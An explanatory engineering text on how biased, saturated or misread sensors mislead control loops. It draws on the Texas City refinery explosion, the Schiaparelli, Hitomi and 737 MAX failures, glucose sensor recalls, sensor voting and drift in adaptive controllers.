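A level transmitter at BP's refinery in Texas City behaved like the overloaded counter on 23 March 2005, when its reading fell as a tower filled with liquid. Operators were restarting the 52 m distillation tower, which separates light hydrocarbons from heavy ones, and filled it until liquid overflowed at the top. Flammable liquid then escaped from a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) explains why the reading fell.

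The transmitter covered only a 1.5 m span within the bottom 2.7 m of the tower. It weighed a body hanging in the liquid. As the liquid rose around the body, buoyancy made it lighter and the reading went up. Once the liquid covered the body, the buoyancy depended only on the liquid's density, not its level.

The furnace was heating the liquid, which made it less dense. The CSB calculated that the submerged transmitter would read 100% in a liquid with 0.705 times the density of water. The hydrocarbons in the tower were at about 0.67 when cold and 0.55 at the temperature reached when the tower overflowed, and at 0.55 the transmitter would read 78%. The board's reconstruction gives these figures for the morning and early afternoon:

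| Time | Actual level (m) | Transmitter reading | Level implied by the reading (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 20 | 93% | 2.6 |
| 11:50 | 30 | 88% | 2.6 |
| 12:42 | 43 | 80% | 2.4 |
| 13:04 | 48 | 78% | 2.4 |

The transmitter's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower processed a different liquid. With the right calibration, the reading would have stayed at the top of its scale. That reading would not have shown the true level either, but it would not have suggested that the tower was emptying.

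People were part of this loop. The startup procedure called for an automatic controller to hold the level reading at 50% by adjusting the drain valve. Instead, the operator at the control board closed the valve by hand after a rushed conversation about which storage tanks were full. Because the reading never fell below 78%, the controller would have kept trying to drain the tower. The falling reading misled the operator, who expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up.

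The CSB argues against blaming the accident on individual carelessness. In 15 of the last 19 startups, including this one, the liquid rose above the transmitter's range. Operators kept the level high because they knew that too little liquid could damage the furnace. One high-level alarm had been on since 3:09 a.m., a separate one never sounded, and the glass tube for checking the level by eye had been too dirty to read for years. The operator was also running two other units and had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row.

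The flow readings could have revealed the problem. Liquid was entering at 20,000 barrels a day, which raises the level in a tower of this size by nearly 12 m an hour. The tower held about 4 m when filling resumed at 9:51, so by 11:16 it should have held about 21 m, close to the CSB's figure of 20 m. A faulty flow reading showed 4,100 barrels a day leaving the tower, but even at that rate the level would have been about 17 m. The control system showed inflow and outflow on separate screens and did not calculate the difference.

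### How Schiaparelli came to compute a negative altitude

Schiaparelli, a European test lander, crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016 after a sensor saturated for about a second. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) reports the findings of an inquiry by the European Space Agency (ESA). Gyroscopes in the inertial measurement unit measured how fast the lander was turning, and software added up the turning rate over time to calculate the lander's attitude, or which way it was pointing. This calculation is an integration, like the controller's running total in the heated room, so a brief error in the rate leaves a lasting error in the attitude.

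ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) reports that the parachute opened at an altitude of 12 km and a speed of 1,730 km/h. The lander began to swing about 2.5 times a second, and its turning rate about one axis exceeded the gyroscope's limit. The gyroscope unit flagged the saturation, and while the flag was set, the software integrated the limit value as if it were the true rate.

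The saturation flag stayed on too long. Lakdawalla (2016) quotes an ESA statement that the saturation reading lasted about one second. The lander was swinging back and forth during that time, so much of its real rotation cancelled out. Because the software used a constant value that did not cancel, its calculated attitude was wrong by about 165 degrees, which meant almost upside down. In reality, the swinging soon died away and the lander hung nearly upright under its parachute.

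The wrong attitude did no harm until the radar came on, nearly a minute later. The radar correctly measured the distance to the ground along its beams, and the software multiplied this distance by the cosine of the beam's angle from the vertical to get the altitude. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a measured distance of 3.7 km would become an altitude of −3.6 km.

A consistency check compared the radar's measurements with the motion calculated from the inertial unit, and it failed for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that any such failure would come from the radar, so they did not have the software respond by checking its attitude estimate. They had also reasoned that the lander could not land without the radar, so they had the software use the radar's measurements anyway once the time limit passed.

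With the calculated altitude below zero, the software released the parachute almost immediately, and the thrusters fired two seconds later. The software was designed to stop the thrusters when the sum of the lander's kinetic and potential energy fell below a threshold. It calculated the potential energy from the altitude, so the large negative value put the sum below the threshold at once. The thrusters stopped after 3 seconds, as soon as the control logic allowed, at an actual altitude of about 3.7 km. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017) gives the planned firing time as 30 seconds and the impact speed as 540 km/h.

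The inquiry found no fault in the inertial unit. It named four root causes:

1. The model of the parachute predicted much gentler motion than the lander met.
2. The saturation flag stayed up too long, and the software handled saturation badly.
3. The designers paid too little attention to detecting and recovering from failures.
4. The project managed its subcontractors and its acceptance of hardware poorly.

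The project team believed the flag would last 15 milliseconds, but nobody recorded that figure when accepting the unit or tested the unit's saturation behaviour after delivery. If the error built up evenly over one second, a 15-millisecond flag would have produced an error of only about 2.5 degrees. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded with a flag that short.

The project's simulations had produced turning rates above 150 degrees per second, but nobody treated saturation as a hazard. After the crash, NASA ran more detailed simulations in which the rate often exceeded the gyroscope's limit, and the inquiry concluded that saturation was to be expected.

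The flag's duration, which Tolker-Nielsen calls the fundamental cause, explains only how the attitude estimate went wrong. More than 80 seconds passed between the saturation and the release of the parachute, and the inquiry believed the lander could still have landed by using the radar to work out its attitude. A shorter flag would have saved the mission, but the weak recovery logic would have remained in place for the next one.

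### Design choices and their costs

The simplest protection is a sensor with a wide enough range. In a discussion of accidents that include Texas City, UKOPA (2025), an association of British pipeline operators, recommends detecting levels over the full possible range, not just the normal operating range. But a wider range makes readings less precise. An instrument accurate to 1% of its span is accurate to 1.5 cm over 1.5 m, but only to 52 cm over the whole tower. Operators who have to protect a furnace from running dry need the finer scale, so the tower needs two instruments, both of which require maintenance.

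Choosing the margin also requires a realistic worst case. The Schiaparelli project relied on many simulated landings with randomly varied conditions, but all of them used the same inadequate parachute model. The inquiry recommended adding a worst-case analysis that deliberately combines the most unfavourable conditions.

A designer can also have the software treat a saturated value as missing. A sensor stuck at its limit of 18 °C shows only that the room is at 18 °C or above, so the software should not use 18 in its calculations. The controller must then rely on an estimate, which gets less reliable the longer the gap lasts. For the next Mars mission, the inquiry suggested that the software could ignore the gyroscopes while the parachute opens. That would prevent a repeat of Schiaparelli's error, but the software would also miss any real change of attitude then. The method would not have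 helped at Texas City, where the submerged transmitter read less than 100% and so did not appear saturated.

Freezing the integrator stops the running total from growing while the sensor is at its limit. In the heated room, this holds the heater at 1.8 kW and the room at 18 °C instead of 40 °C. The room is 2 °C too cold, and the controller cannot respond if the room gets warmer. If the outdoor temperature rises to 10 °C, the room warms to 28 °C while the display stays at 18 °C.

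Plausibility limits reject readings that cannot be true. The inquiry proposed checking that the altitude is not negative and that it does not drop from 3.7 km to below zero within a second. Such checks need little computing, but someone has to choose the limits. If they are too tight, they reject genuine readings in unusual conditions, which may be when the controller most needs them, and if they are too loose, they let errors through. A limit on the transmitter's value would not have revealed the flooded tower, because a level of 78% is plausible, but a limit on the difference between inflow and outflow could have if the flow meters were accurate enough.

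Detecting a bad reading helps little unless the system has a safe response. Switching the heater off prevents overheating, but the pipes may freeze if it is −10 °C outside. Running it at a fixed 2 kW would keep the room at 10 °C in that weather, but would heat it to 35 °C when it is 15 °C outside.

In a refinery, an automatic system can stop the flow into a tower when the level is too high. The CSB listed the lack of such controls among the causes of the Texas City explosion. A false alarm interrupts production and may force another startup. Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, had found that incidents were ten times more likely during startups than in normal operation.

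A lander in mid-descent cannot stop, so its fallback has to be another way of landing. Engineers must design and test that alternative as carefully as the main one. On Schiaparelli, the project had already given up redundant electronics for lack of money, and the inquiry found that pressure to meet the launch date encouraged shortcuts in handling failures.

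## Checking one sensor against another

A fallback helps only after someone or something has noticed that the reading is wrong, and a single sensor often gives no sign of it. In the heated room, a reading of 20 °C with the heater at 1.7 kW could mean that the sensor reads 3 °C high and it is 0 °C outdoors, or that the sensor is accurate and it is 3 °C outdoors.

### Why more data from the same sensor does not help

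The controller can experiment, for instance by switching the heater off for an hour and recording how the reading falls, but this can reveal an unknown quantity only if the quantity is observable. In control theory, a quantity is observable if the readings over time, together with the known commands to the plant, are enough to calculate it.

As before, T is the room's temperature, P the heater's power, d the temperature without heating and b the sensor's bias. Here d is an unknown constant load and b is constant and unknown too. The further the room is from its resting temperature, the faster it moves towards it:

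rate of change of T = a(d + 10P − T)

The constant a depends on how quickly the room warms and cools. The controller receives the reading, T + b, and can work out how fast the reading is changing, how fast that rate is changing, and so on. It knows P, so it can subtract the heater's contribution from each of these. What remains is a weighted sum of the three unknowns:

| What the controller can calculate | Weight of T | Weight of d | Weight of b |
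|---|---|---|---|
| The reading | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Its rate of change | −a | a | 0 |
| The rate of change of that rate | a² | −a² | 0 |

These weights form the observability matrix. Solving for three unknowns takes three independent rows, but the third row is the second multiplied by −a, and any further rows are also multiples of the second. The matrix has rank 2, so the three unknowns have no unique solution.

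The table also shows which situations the controller can't tell apart. If the room and the outdoors are both 1 °C warmer and the bias is 1 °C smaller, every row gives the same value. Switching the heater off doesn't help distinguish the two situations, because the rooms cool along curves 1 °C apart while their sensors give identical readings throughout.

Experiments can expose other faults. If a sensor exaggerates every change by 10%, an extra kilowatt raises the reading by 11 °C instead of 10 °C. A controller with an accurate model of the room's response can detect the difference, but it still can't detect the constant part of the error.

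The same problem arises in any linear plant with one sensor, an unknown constant load and an unknown constant bias. Suppose n numbers describe the plant's internal state. Steady offsets in the state, load and bias stay hidden if they satisfy n equations that keep the plant at rest and one that keeps the reading unchanged. That gives n + 1 equations in n + 2 unknowns, so a nonzero combination of hidden offsets always exists.

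The same controller issues identical commands in two rooms that produce identical readings, but the rooms' temperatures differ, so it cannot hold both at 20 °C. This is true whatever happens inside the controller, even if it adapts by estimating its sensor's bias. The limit that Chandrasekar and Bernstein prove for standard servo loops involves the same elements, because an actuator offset in the heated room is a constant error in the delivered heat, which acts just like a change in d. They contrast this limit with Davison's earlier work on disturbances that the controller can measure and therefore compensate for directly.

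*Tracking, disturbances and zero offset* (Rawlings, 2022) describes moving a system's measured outputs as a standard objective of feedback. An estimator that attributes the whole discrepancy to the weather can meet that objective while leaving the room cold.

### Residuals and votes

An outdoor thermometer resolves the ambiguity if the outdoor temperature is the only unknown load. It adds a row with the weights 0, 1, 0 to the table, which raises the rank to 3. At 0 °C outdoors and 1.7 kW, the controller can predict a room temperature of 17 °C. The reading is 20 °C, so the residual, the difference between the reading and the prediction, is 3 °C.

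Even with an accurate sensor, sunshine through the window or an error in the model could produce the same residual. If a kilowatt may warm the room by anywhere from 9 to 11 °C, the prediction at 1.7 kW may be wrong by up to 1.7 °C in either direction. The designer has to set the alarm threshold above such discrepancies, so biases smaller than the threshold go unnoticed.

A second thermometer in the room allows a much tighter comparison, since sunshine and heating affect both instruments. If each is accurate to within 0.4 °C, their readings should differ by at most 0.8 °C. A larger difference shows that at least one is wrong, but not which. Readings of 20 °C and 17 °C could equally come from a 20 °C room with one sensor reading low or a 17 °C room with one reading high.

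With three sensors, a controller can identify a faulty one, provided the other two work. If the readings are 23.0, 20.1 and 19.9 °C, a majority vote rejects the 23.0 °C from the sensor beside the lamp. A simple way to vote is to use the middle reading, here 20.1 °C, because the lamp's heat doesn't pull it up as it does the average.

If a faulty sensor can give any reading, tolerating q faulty sensors generally requires 2q + 1 sensors measuring the same quantity. With only 2q, half could read 20 °C and the other half 17 °C, with no way to tell which half is faulty. With 2q + 1, at least q + 1 are good, so the middle reading either comes from a good sensor or lies between two good readings, whatever the faulty sensors read. Detecting a fault takes only q + 1 sensors, because at least one is good and its reading will differ from those of the faulty sensors.

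The rule holds only if q is the largest number of sensors that fail together. Suppose each of three sensors has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that two or more fail is about 3 in 10,000. Now add a 1 in 1,000 chance of something that affects all three in the same way, such as a bad production batch or a new lamp below the shelf they share. This shared cause is more than three times as likely to defeat the vote as independent failures are. Adding two more sensors cuts the independent risk to about 1 in 100,000 but doesn't change the shared risk.

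A designer therefore gains more from sensors that differ in location, maker and physical principle than from extra copies of one model. The software also has to keep the sensors separate, and its failure to do so was part of the problem on the Japanese satellite Hitomi.

### How Hitomi's controller spun a satellite that was still

Hitomi, an X-ray observatory, broke up in orbit on 26 March 2016, 38 days after launch. The satellite was out of contact when the trouble began, so the Japanese space agency, JAXA, reconstructed the events from telemetry and simulations in its *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016).

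Hitomi determined its attitude using gyroscopes and a star tracker, a camera that works out attitude from the positions of stars. As on Schiaparelli, the software added up the turning rates measured by the gyroscopes. A small constant error, or bias, in the gyroscopes would make this sum drift, so the star tracker provided a correction. A Kalman filter combined the data from the two instruments and used the differences between them to estimate the bias.

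After each turn towards a new target, the satellite reset the filter with a high gain, so that its estimates would settle quickly and observations could resume. Each time, the bias estimate briefly became too large, until further measurements from the star tracker brought it back down. On 26 March the tracker dropped out soon after the reset, at about 4:10 a.m. Japanese time, and the estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees an hour.

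The satellite was not rotating, but the software subtracted this false bias and calculated that it was. Flywheels on board then turned the satellite until the calculated rotation was zero, when it was actually rotating at about 21.7 degrees an hour. The lamp beside the thermostat caused the same kind of error, but here the bias came from the software instead of the sensor.

The star tracker was working again by about 4:14 and measured the attitude correctly, but the software rejected its readings whenever they differed from the calculated attitude by more than 1 degree. At 21.7 degrees an hour, the error reached that limit in 2 minutes and 46 seconds, and the tracker had been out for longer than that. The software therefore kept rejecting the only measurement that could have corrected the estimate, and the error kept growing.

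The designers chose this rule because the star tracker produced occasional noise, the gyroscopes were fairly accurate by themselves, and staff on the ground could intervene. But a residual between two sources shows only that they disagree, and the rule always favoured the gyroscopes. It also treated a momentary spike and a lasting difference alike. This disagreement continued for more than five hours, and a limit on how long the software could reject the tracker would have distinguished it from noise.

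A sun sensor could have shown which source was right. The project had decided not to use it to check whether the satellite was facing the Sun, because it measured accurately over only 20 degrees and the satellite could normally point up to 30 degrees from its usual angle to the Sun. The designers feared that it would trigger needless emergency stops and reduce observing time. The software used the calculated attitude for the check instead, and that estimate was wrong. By the last contact, which began at 9:52, the true angle had reached about 123 degrees.

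Telemetry from earlier contacts also showed that the solar panels were producing less power and that parts of the satellite were unexpectedly warm or cold. The project had discussed an automatic alarm for a star tracker whose data the software kept rejecting, but it relied on the ground staff instead. JAXA found that the project had not communicated the procedure well enough.

Hitomi carried two star trackers but was using only one that day, because engineers had not finished adjusting their settings in orbit. Both units had dropped out or given invalid data in a similar way before, 19 times in all, so the second would not have been a fully independent check. It could still have helped, because the dropouts probably occurred when a tracker had too few bright stars to work with, and the second would have faced a different part of the sky.

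The false estimate and an operator's mistake together destroyed the satellite. When the flywheels neared their limit, the satellite switched to a safe mode in which thrusters, guided by the sun sensor, should have turned it towards the Sun. But on 25 February an operator had entered some thruster settings with the wrong sign, and nobody had run the simulation that would have revealed the mistake. The thrusters made the satellite spin faster until its solar panels broke off. With correct settings, it would probably have ended up facing the Sun, waiting for commands.

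### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after a faulty sensor on each activated an automatic system. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The American aviation regulator's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) sets out the design faults and the remedies.

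The system, MCAS, was meant to correct how the aircraft's controls felt to pilots. The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. At high angles of attack (the angle at which air meets the wing), these engines make the control column easier to pull than regulations allow. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

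If that sensor gave a falsely high value, MCAS pushed the nose down in ordinary flight. The pilots could counter this with an electric trim switch, but releasing the switch reset the system, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of where it already was. After several commands, the pilots could no longer raise the nose with the control column alone.

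A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft, and nobody caught the error. A warning that the two sensors disagreed was supposed to be standard on every MAX, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display.

Boeing changed the software in several ways:

- MCAS now uses both sensors and does not act on a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees.
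- It can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high.
- It has to stop while the pilots still have enough control to manage the aircraft with the column.
- The disagreement warning works on every aircraft.

When two sensors disagree, the comparison cannot show which one is wrong. Two are still enough for MCAS because it operates only in rare conditions, so it can switch itself off when they disagree and leave the flying to the pilots. Hitomi could not do the same, because a satellite cannot point at anything without an attitude estimate. Whether two sensors are enough therefore depends on what happens when the system stops. MCAS's limits on repetition and total movement also protect against faults that the comparison misses, such as an equal error in both sensors.

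### Errors that trigger an action

A thermostat adjusts the heating until its reading matches the set temperature, so a sensor that reads 3 °C high keeps the room 3 °C too cold. MCAS instead acted when a value crossed a threshold, and in such systems the harm depends little on the size of the sensor's error.

Suppose the heated room has a frost guard that runs the heater at full power for an hour whenever its own sensor reads below 5 °C. If this sensor reads 3 °C low, the guard switches on when the room drops below 8 °C. Above that temperature it stays off, as it should, so a tester who tried it only in a warm room would find no fault.

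If the false value persists, the guard switches on again each time the hour is up. The fixed steps then add up, much as integral action does with a stuck sensor. Limiting the number of steps or their total contains this buildup. Such a limit does little against a steady bias in a thermostat, because the heater stays well within its normal range.

On 25 February 2009, Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam when its left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read −8 feet while the plane was at almost 2,000 feet. The autothrottle relied on that altimeter and cut the engines to idle, as it would just before touchdown. The right altimeter was working, but the autothrottle did not compare the two. The Dutch Safety Board found that the crew noticed the loss of speed too late. The aircraft crashed short of the runway, and nine people died.

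### Glucose sensors that read low

Insulin pumps for people with diabetes combine both kinds of control. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose levels, and an automated pump adjusts the delivery of insulin, which lowers glucose. Tandem Diabetes' *FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus Sensor Readings on the t:slim X2 Insulin Pump* describes a pump that uses the sensor's readings to predict glucose levels and adjust insulin every five minutes. Many pumps also stop insulin altogether when glucose appears dangerously low.

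In November 2025 the sensor's manufacturer, Abbott, warned that some FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings. Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one production line and estimated that it affected about 3 million sensors in the United States, roughly half of them already used or expired. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the recall its most serious classification in February 2026. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* reports 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault as of 7 January.

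The notice describes people making wrong decisions, such as eating too many carbohydrates or skipping insulin, and gives no figure for those who used automated pumps. A pump can make the same kind of mistake without any human decision. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* explains that a sensor that reads low raises the risk of high glucose, and one that reads high raises the risk of low glucose. If a pump holds the reading at 6 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) and the sensor reads 3 mmol/L low, the true level is 9 mmol/L.

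Pinnacle Health's *Freestyle Libre 3 Plus sensor manufacturing issue* explains that falsely low readings could lead one combination of pump and software, Ypso with CamAPS, to reduce insulin while the user's true glucose rose very high. New Zealand's national health service reported severe cases, including intensive care admissions with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by too little insulin. Health workers set out to contact about 1,800 users because some had apparently missed or misunderstood the earlier warnings, and some faulty sensors had probably been distributed after the recall.

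A false sensor reading can affect glucose even after the sensor recovers. *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, a case report about a child with type 1 diabetes, describes readings that fell because of pressure on the sensor and, sometimes, local cooling. The pump reduced or stopped insulin in response, and glucose often rose too high after the reading had returned to normal. The report suggests that a shortage of insulin may have caused the rise. One child's history cannot prove that, but the sequence is expected with a pump that cuts insulin when readings fall.

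A glucose sensor can be checked against a finger-prick blood test on a separate meter, but the errors this catches depend on the threshold. A trial protocol for children and adolescents, *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin*, called for finger-prick tests before breakfast and dinner, and for recalibration if the sensor differed from the meter by more than 3.0 mmol/L. The system stopped insulin at sensor values of 4.3 mmol/L or less. A sensor that read 2.9 mmol/L too low would therefore have passed the check, but at a true level of 7.2 mmol/L, well above dangerously low levels, it would have shown 4.3 and the system would have stopped insulin. The team had based the check on simulations of the risk of high and low glucose, and a tighter limit would have meant more recalibrations.

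A second sensor of the same model would be a poor check if it came from the same production line. New Zealand's regulator, Medsafe, advises users in *Recall of FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus CGM sensors (some batches only)* (2025) to use a blood glucose meter whenever they have any doubt about a reading. That check is independent, but it relies on the user to doubt the reading, and a low number on the display may look ordinary.

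Some pumps can automatically switch to delivering insulin at a rate that no longer depends on the sensor, according to a comparison by ADCES (2026), an American association of diabetes educators. A pump may do this if it loses the sensor's signal, reaches a limit on insulin delivery, or detects a possible problem with the sensor's accuracy. A limit on delivery is a sensible trigger because glucose should usually rise after a long spell with very little insulin, so a reading that stays low may be wrong. But exercise can also keep glucose low, so the pump has to distinguish an unknown load from an unknown bias, as in the heated room.

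Unlike MCAS, an insulin pump cannot safely respond by stopping. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) relays a notice from November 2026 about certain Tandem Mobi pumps that falsely detected blockages in the insulin flow. The pumps then suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and resumed treatment. By 28 October the manufacturer had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. Missing a real blockage and stopping for a false one both leave the patient without enough insulin, so the designer cannot make the alarm safe merely by making it more sensitive.

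### An acceptance test

Anyone judging a finished system should compare the target quantity with the setpoint, using an instrument that the loop never uses. In the heated room, that means a portable thermometer on the desk. If the controller also received the thermometer's signal, a software fault could affect the check too. Hitomi had this problem when its software checked the direction of the Sun against its own attitude estimate.

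One comparison is not enough. The table gives the room's error (true temperature minus setpoint) for the three faulty thermostats from earlier, assuming integral action and the same outside-wall temperatures as before.

| Thermostat | Set to 18 °C, 0 °C outdoors | Set to 18 °C, −10 °C outdoors | Set to 24 °C, 0 °C outdoors | Set to 24 °C, −10 °C outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beside a lamp | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
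| Beside the heater | −3.0 | −4.7 | −4.0 | −5.7 |
| On the cold wall | +2.0 | +3.25 | +3.5 | +4.75 |

With a setpoint of 18 °C on the milder day, the thermostat beside the lamp and the one beside the heater have the same error. A tester who checked only this case might raise the dial by 3 °C in both rooms. This would correct the first room, but on the colder day the second would still be 2.2 °C below the intended 18 °C. The other columns distinguish the two faults, because the error beside the lamp is constant, while the error beside the heater is always one-sixth of the difference between the setpoint and the outdoor temperature.

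Changing the setpoint and the load separately lets the tester distinguish their effects on the error. If the error is a constant plus a multiple of the setpoint plus a multiple of the outdoor temperature, the tester can calculate it from measurements under three well-chosen conditions and use a fourth to check whether that formula is adequate. A tester who cannot wait for cold weather can open a window or add a fan heater, as long as the change resembles one that will occur in normal use.

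The test conditions should include restarts and short sensor interruptions as well as steady operation. Hitomi's filter had recovered from its temporary error after earlier manoeuvres, but failed when a dropout came at the wrong moment. For a system with a threshold, the tester has to bring the quantity close to the threshold from both sides, since a frost guard that works correctly at 20 °C may still switch on at 7.9 °C.

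The reference instrument also needs evidence that it is accurate. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, the FAA required airlines to hold each angle-of-attack vane at known positions with a fixture and check the resulting values. This kind of test can find an error that both sensors share, which would not show up when they are compared with each other. But it checks the sensors on the ground, and a complete test also has to cover how the system uses their readings.

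The pass mark should allow for the reference's error. If the room may be at most 0.5 °C from the setpoint and the portable thermometer is accurate to 0.2 °C, the measured difference must not exceed 0.3 °C in any of the conditions. The tester also has to repeat the comparison, because a sensor that is accurate on the first day but drifts by 1 °C a year reaches the 0.5 °C limit within six months.

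## Controllers that adjust themselves to a faulty sensor

An adaptive controller changes its own parameters while it runs, whereas the thermostats above keep the gain their designer gave them. It has an ordinary loop that acts on the reading and a second, slower loop that compares the readings with a reference model's predictions and adjusts the parameters until the two agree. The reference model describes how the designer wants the system to behave, for instance that an aircraft should follow a commanded pitch rate with a lag of half a second. Engineers use adaptive control where the plant changes too much for one fixed setting, as an aircraft does when it climbs into thin air and its control surfaces lose most of their effect.

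The control loop and the loop that adjusts its parameters rely on the same sensor, so an error in the reading distorts both what the controller does now and the parameters it will use from then on.

### A gain that never stops rising

Suppose it is 0 °C outdoors and the heated room has a proportional controller that starts from a preset 2 kW and has a loop gain of 4. The controller also raises its own gain at a rate proportional to the square of the error, which is the difference between the reading and the setpoint. An error of 1 °C raises the gain by 1 per hour. With an accurate sensor, the room stays at 20 °C, the error is zero, and the gain stays at 4.

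With the lamp on, the reading settles 3/(1 + L) degrees above the setpoint, which is 0.6 °C at first. The gain L therefore initially rises by 0.36 an hour, and it reaches 19 after about 12 days. By then the reading is 0.15 °C above the setpoint, but the room has cooled from 17.6 °C to 17.15 °C. The gain keeps rising because adaptation stops only when the reading equals the setpoint, which no finite gain can achieve.

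Control engineers call this parameter drift. A plant with a single equation shows where it leads. Let x be the target quantity, with a desired value of zero, and let u be the controller's action. Writing x' for the rate of change of x, suppose

x' = ax + u

If a is positive, the plant runs away from zero when left alone, like a broom balanced on its handle. The sensor has a constant bias β, the controller pushes against the reading y with gain k, and the slower loop raises the gain at a speed set by γ:

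y = x + β

u = −ky

k' = γy²

With a true sensor (β = 0), this rule works well, and the designer does not need to know a. The gain rises past a, x then shrinks to zero, and the gain stops rising. If a = γ = 1 and the system starts with x = 1 and k = 0, the gain ends at 1 + √2, or about 2.4.

With a bias, replacing x by y − β gives

y' = (a − k)y − aβ

Once k is well above a, the reading stays close to the value that makes the right-hand side zero:

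y ≈ −aβ/(k − a)

As k grows, the reading tends to 0 and the true state tends to −β. But the reading never quite gets to zero, so the gain keeps rising at the rate γa²β²/(k − a)². Solving that equation gives, for large t,

k ≈ a + (3γa²β²t)^(1/3)

The cube root makes the growth slow, but it has no upper limit. With a, β and γ all equal to 1:

| Time | Gain | Reading | True state |
|---|---|---|---|
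| 100 | 7.7 | −0.15 | −1.15 |
| 1,000 | 15.4 | −0.07 | −1.07 |
| 10,000 | 32.1 | −0.03 | −1.03 |

In theory the rising gain does no harm, but real loops have delays. If each action takes 0.1 time units to have an effect, the loop can sustain an oscillation at the frequency ω where tan(0.1ω) = ω, which is about 15.0. The gain at that frequency is √(1 + ω²), or about 15.1, and any higher gain makes the loop unstable. The drifting gain reaches this limit at about t = 930. From then on, the oscillation increases y², which raises the gain faster and strengthens the oscillation further.

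Up to that moment the reading has only improved. An engineer could test such a system for 900 time units, find it better at the end than at the start, and see it fail soon afterwards with no change in the plant, the sensor or the commands. The gain is more useful to watch, because it should level off. A rising gain doesn't prove that the sensor is bad, though, because in the heated room a lasting cold spell also holds the reading away from the setpoint and drives the gain up.

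### Repairs that limit the gain

Designers have three standard ways to stop the drift. A dead zone switches the adaptation off while the reading is within a chosen distance of zero. Leakage adds a term −σk to the gain law, which constantly pulls the gain down. Projection caps the gain. The table applies each one to the plant above, still with a, β and γ equal to 1.

| Repair | Final gain | Reading | True state |
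|---|---|---|---|
| None, at t = 1,000 | 15.4 and rising | −0.07 | −1.07 |
| Dead zone of 0.2 | 6.0 | −0.20 | −1.20 |
| Leakage with σ = 0.01 | 5.3 | −0.23 | −1.23 |
| Ceiling of 10 | 10.0 | −0.11 | −1.11 |

All three repairs keep the gain below the limit of 15.1, but they leave the whole bias in the true state. They restrict how the controller uses its readings without giving it any new information about β. The state ends slightly further from zero than it does under drift, because this plant pushes the state away from zero and a lower gain counteracts that push less.

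Each repair also depends on a number the designer may not know. A dead zone of 0.2 stops the gain at 6 if the bias is 1, but at 16 if the bias is 3, which is too high for the loop with the delay. A ceiling has to be above the gain that stabilises the plant and below the gain that makes the delayed loop oscillate, so the designer still needs a rough estimate of *a*.

Leakage can leave an error even when the sensor is perfect. With σ = 0.01 and no bias, the gain decays until it only just balances the plant, and x comes to rest 0.1 away from zero. A common compromise is to apply leakage only when the parameters have grown too large. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky use a term that pulls the parameters back only once their combined size passes a set bound.

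### Estimating the bias along with the gain

A controller that can learn its gain may also be able to learn its sensor's bias. Patre and Joshi, in *Accommodating Sensor Bias in MRAC for State Tracking*, tried this at NASA in simulations of a large transport aircraft in level cruise. (MRAC stands for model reference adaptive control, the arrangement described above.) The controller moves the elevator and throttle so that airspeed, pitch angle, pitch rate and angle of attack follow a reference model.

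The usual proof that such a controller is stable assumes that the controller can measure the tracking error, the difference between the aircraft's true state and the model's. A biased sensor makes that assumption false. The bias also passes through the feedback gains and acts on the aircraft as a constant disturbance. As a result, Patre and Joshi could not guarantee that the tracking error, or even the gains, would stay bounded.

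They simulated four cases:

1. The standard adaptive controller used the biased readings directly. The airspeed sensor read 5 m/s high, and the other three sensors had biases too. The errors settled at constant values instead of growing. The aircraft flew 5 m/s too slow and descended at about 4 degrees, steeper than a normal landing approach.
2. The controller also estimated the biases from the same readings. The descent shrank to about 1 degree, but the aircraft still flew 5 m/s too slow.
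3. Patre and Joshi assumed that a separate estimator would find the true biases, without specifying how. All the tracking errors went to zero.
4. They built such an estimator from independent measurements, and again the errors went to zero. This case had biases only in the airspeed (25 m/s) and pitch-rate (10 degrees per second) sensors.

The algebra of the second case explains why it only half worked. The controller subtracts its estimate of the bias from the reading and compares the result with the model. What it can calculate is therefore

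calculated error = true tracking error + error in the bias estimate

Patre and Joshi prove that the adaptation drives this sum to zero and that every signal stays bounded. But the sum can be zero while the aircraft flies 5 m/s too slow, if the bias estimate is wrong by 5 m/s in the other direction. The remaining speed error implies that the controller found almost none of the airspeed bias.

Patre and Joshi note that the estimates should approach the true biases if the commands vary enough to excite all the aircraft's motions. This depends on their earlier assumption that the controller knows the aircraft's trim, its balanced cruising condition. An unknown constant force on the aircraft would be as hard to separate from a sensor bias as the unknown load was in the heated room.

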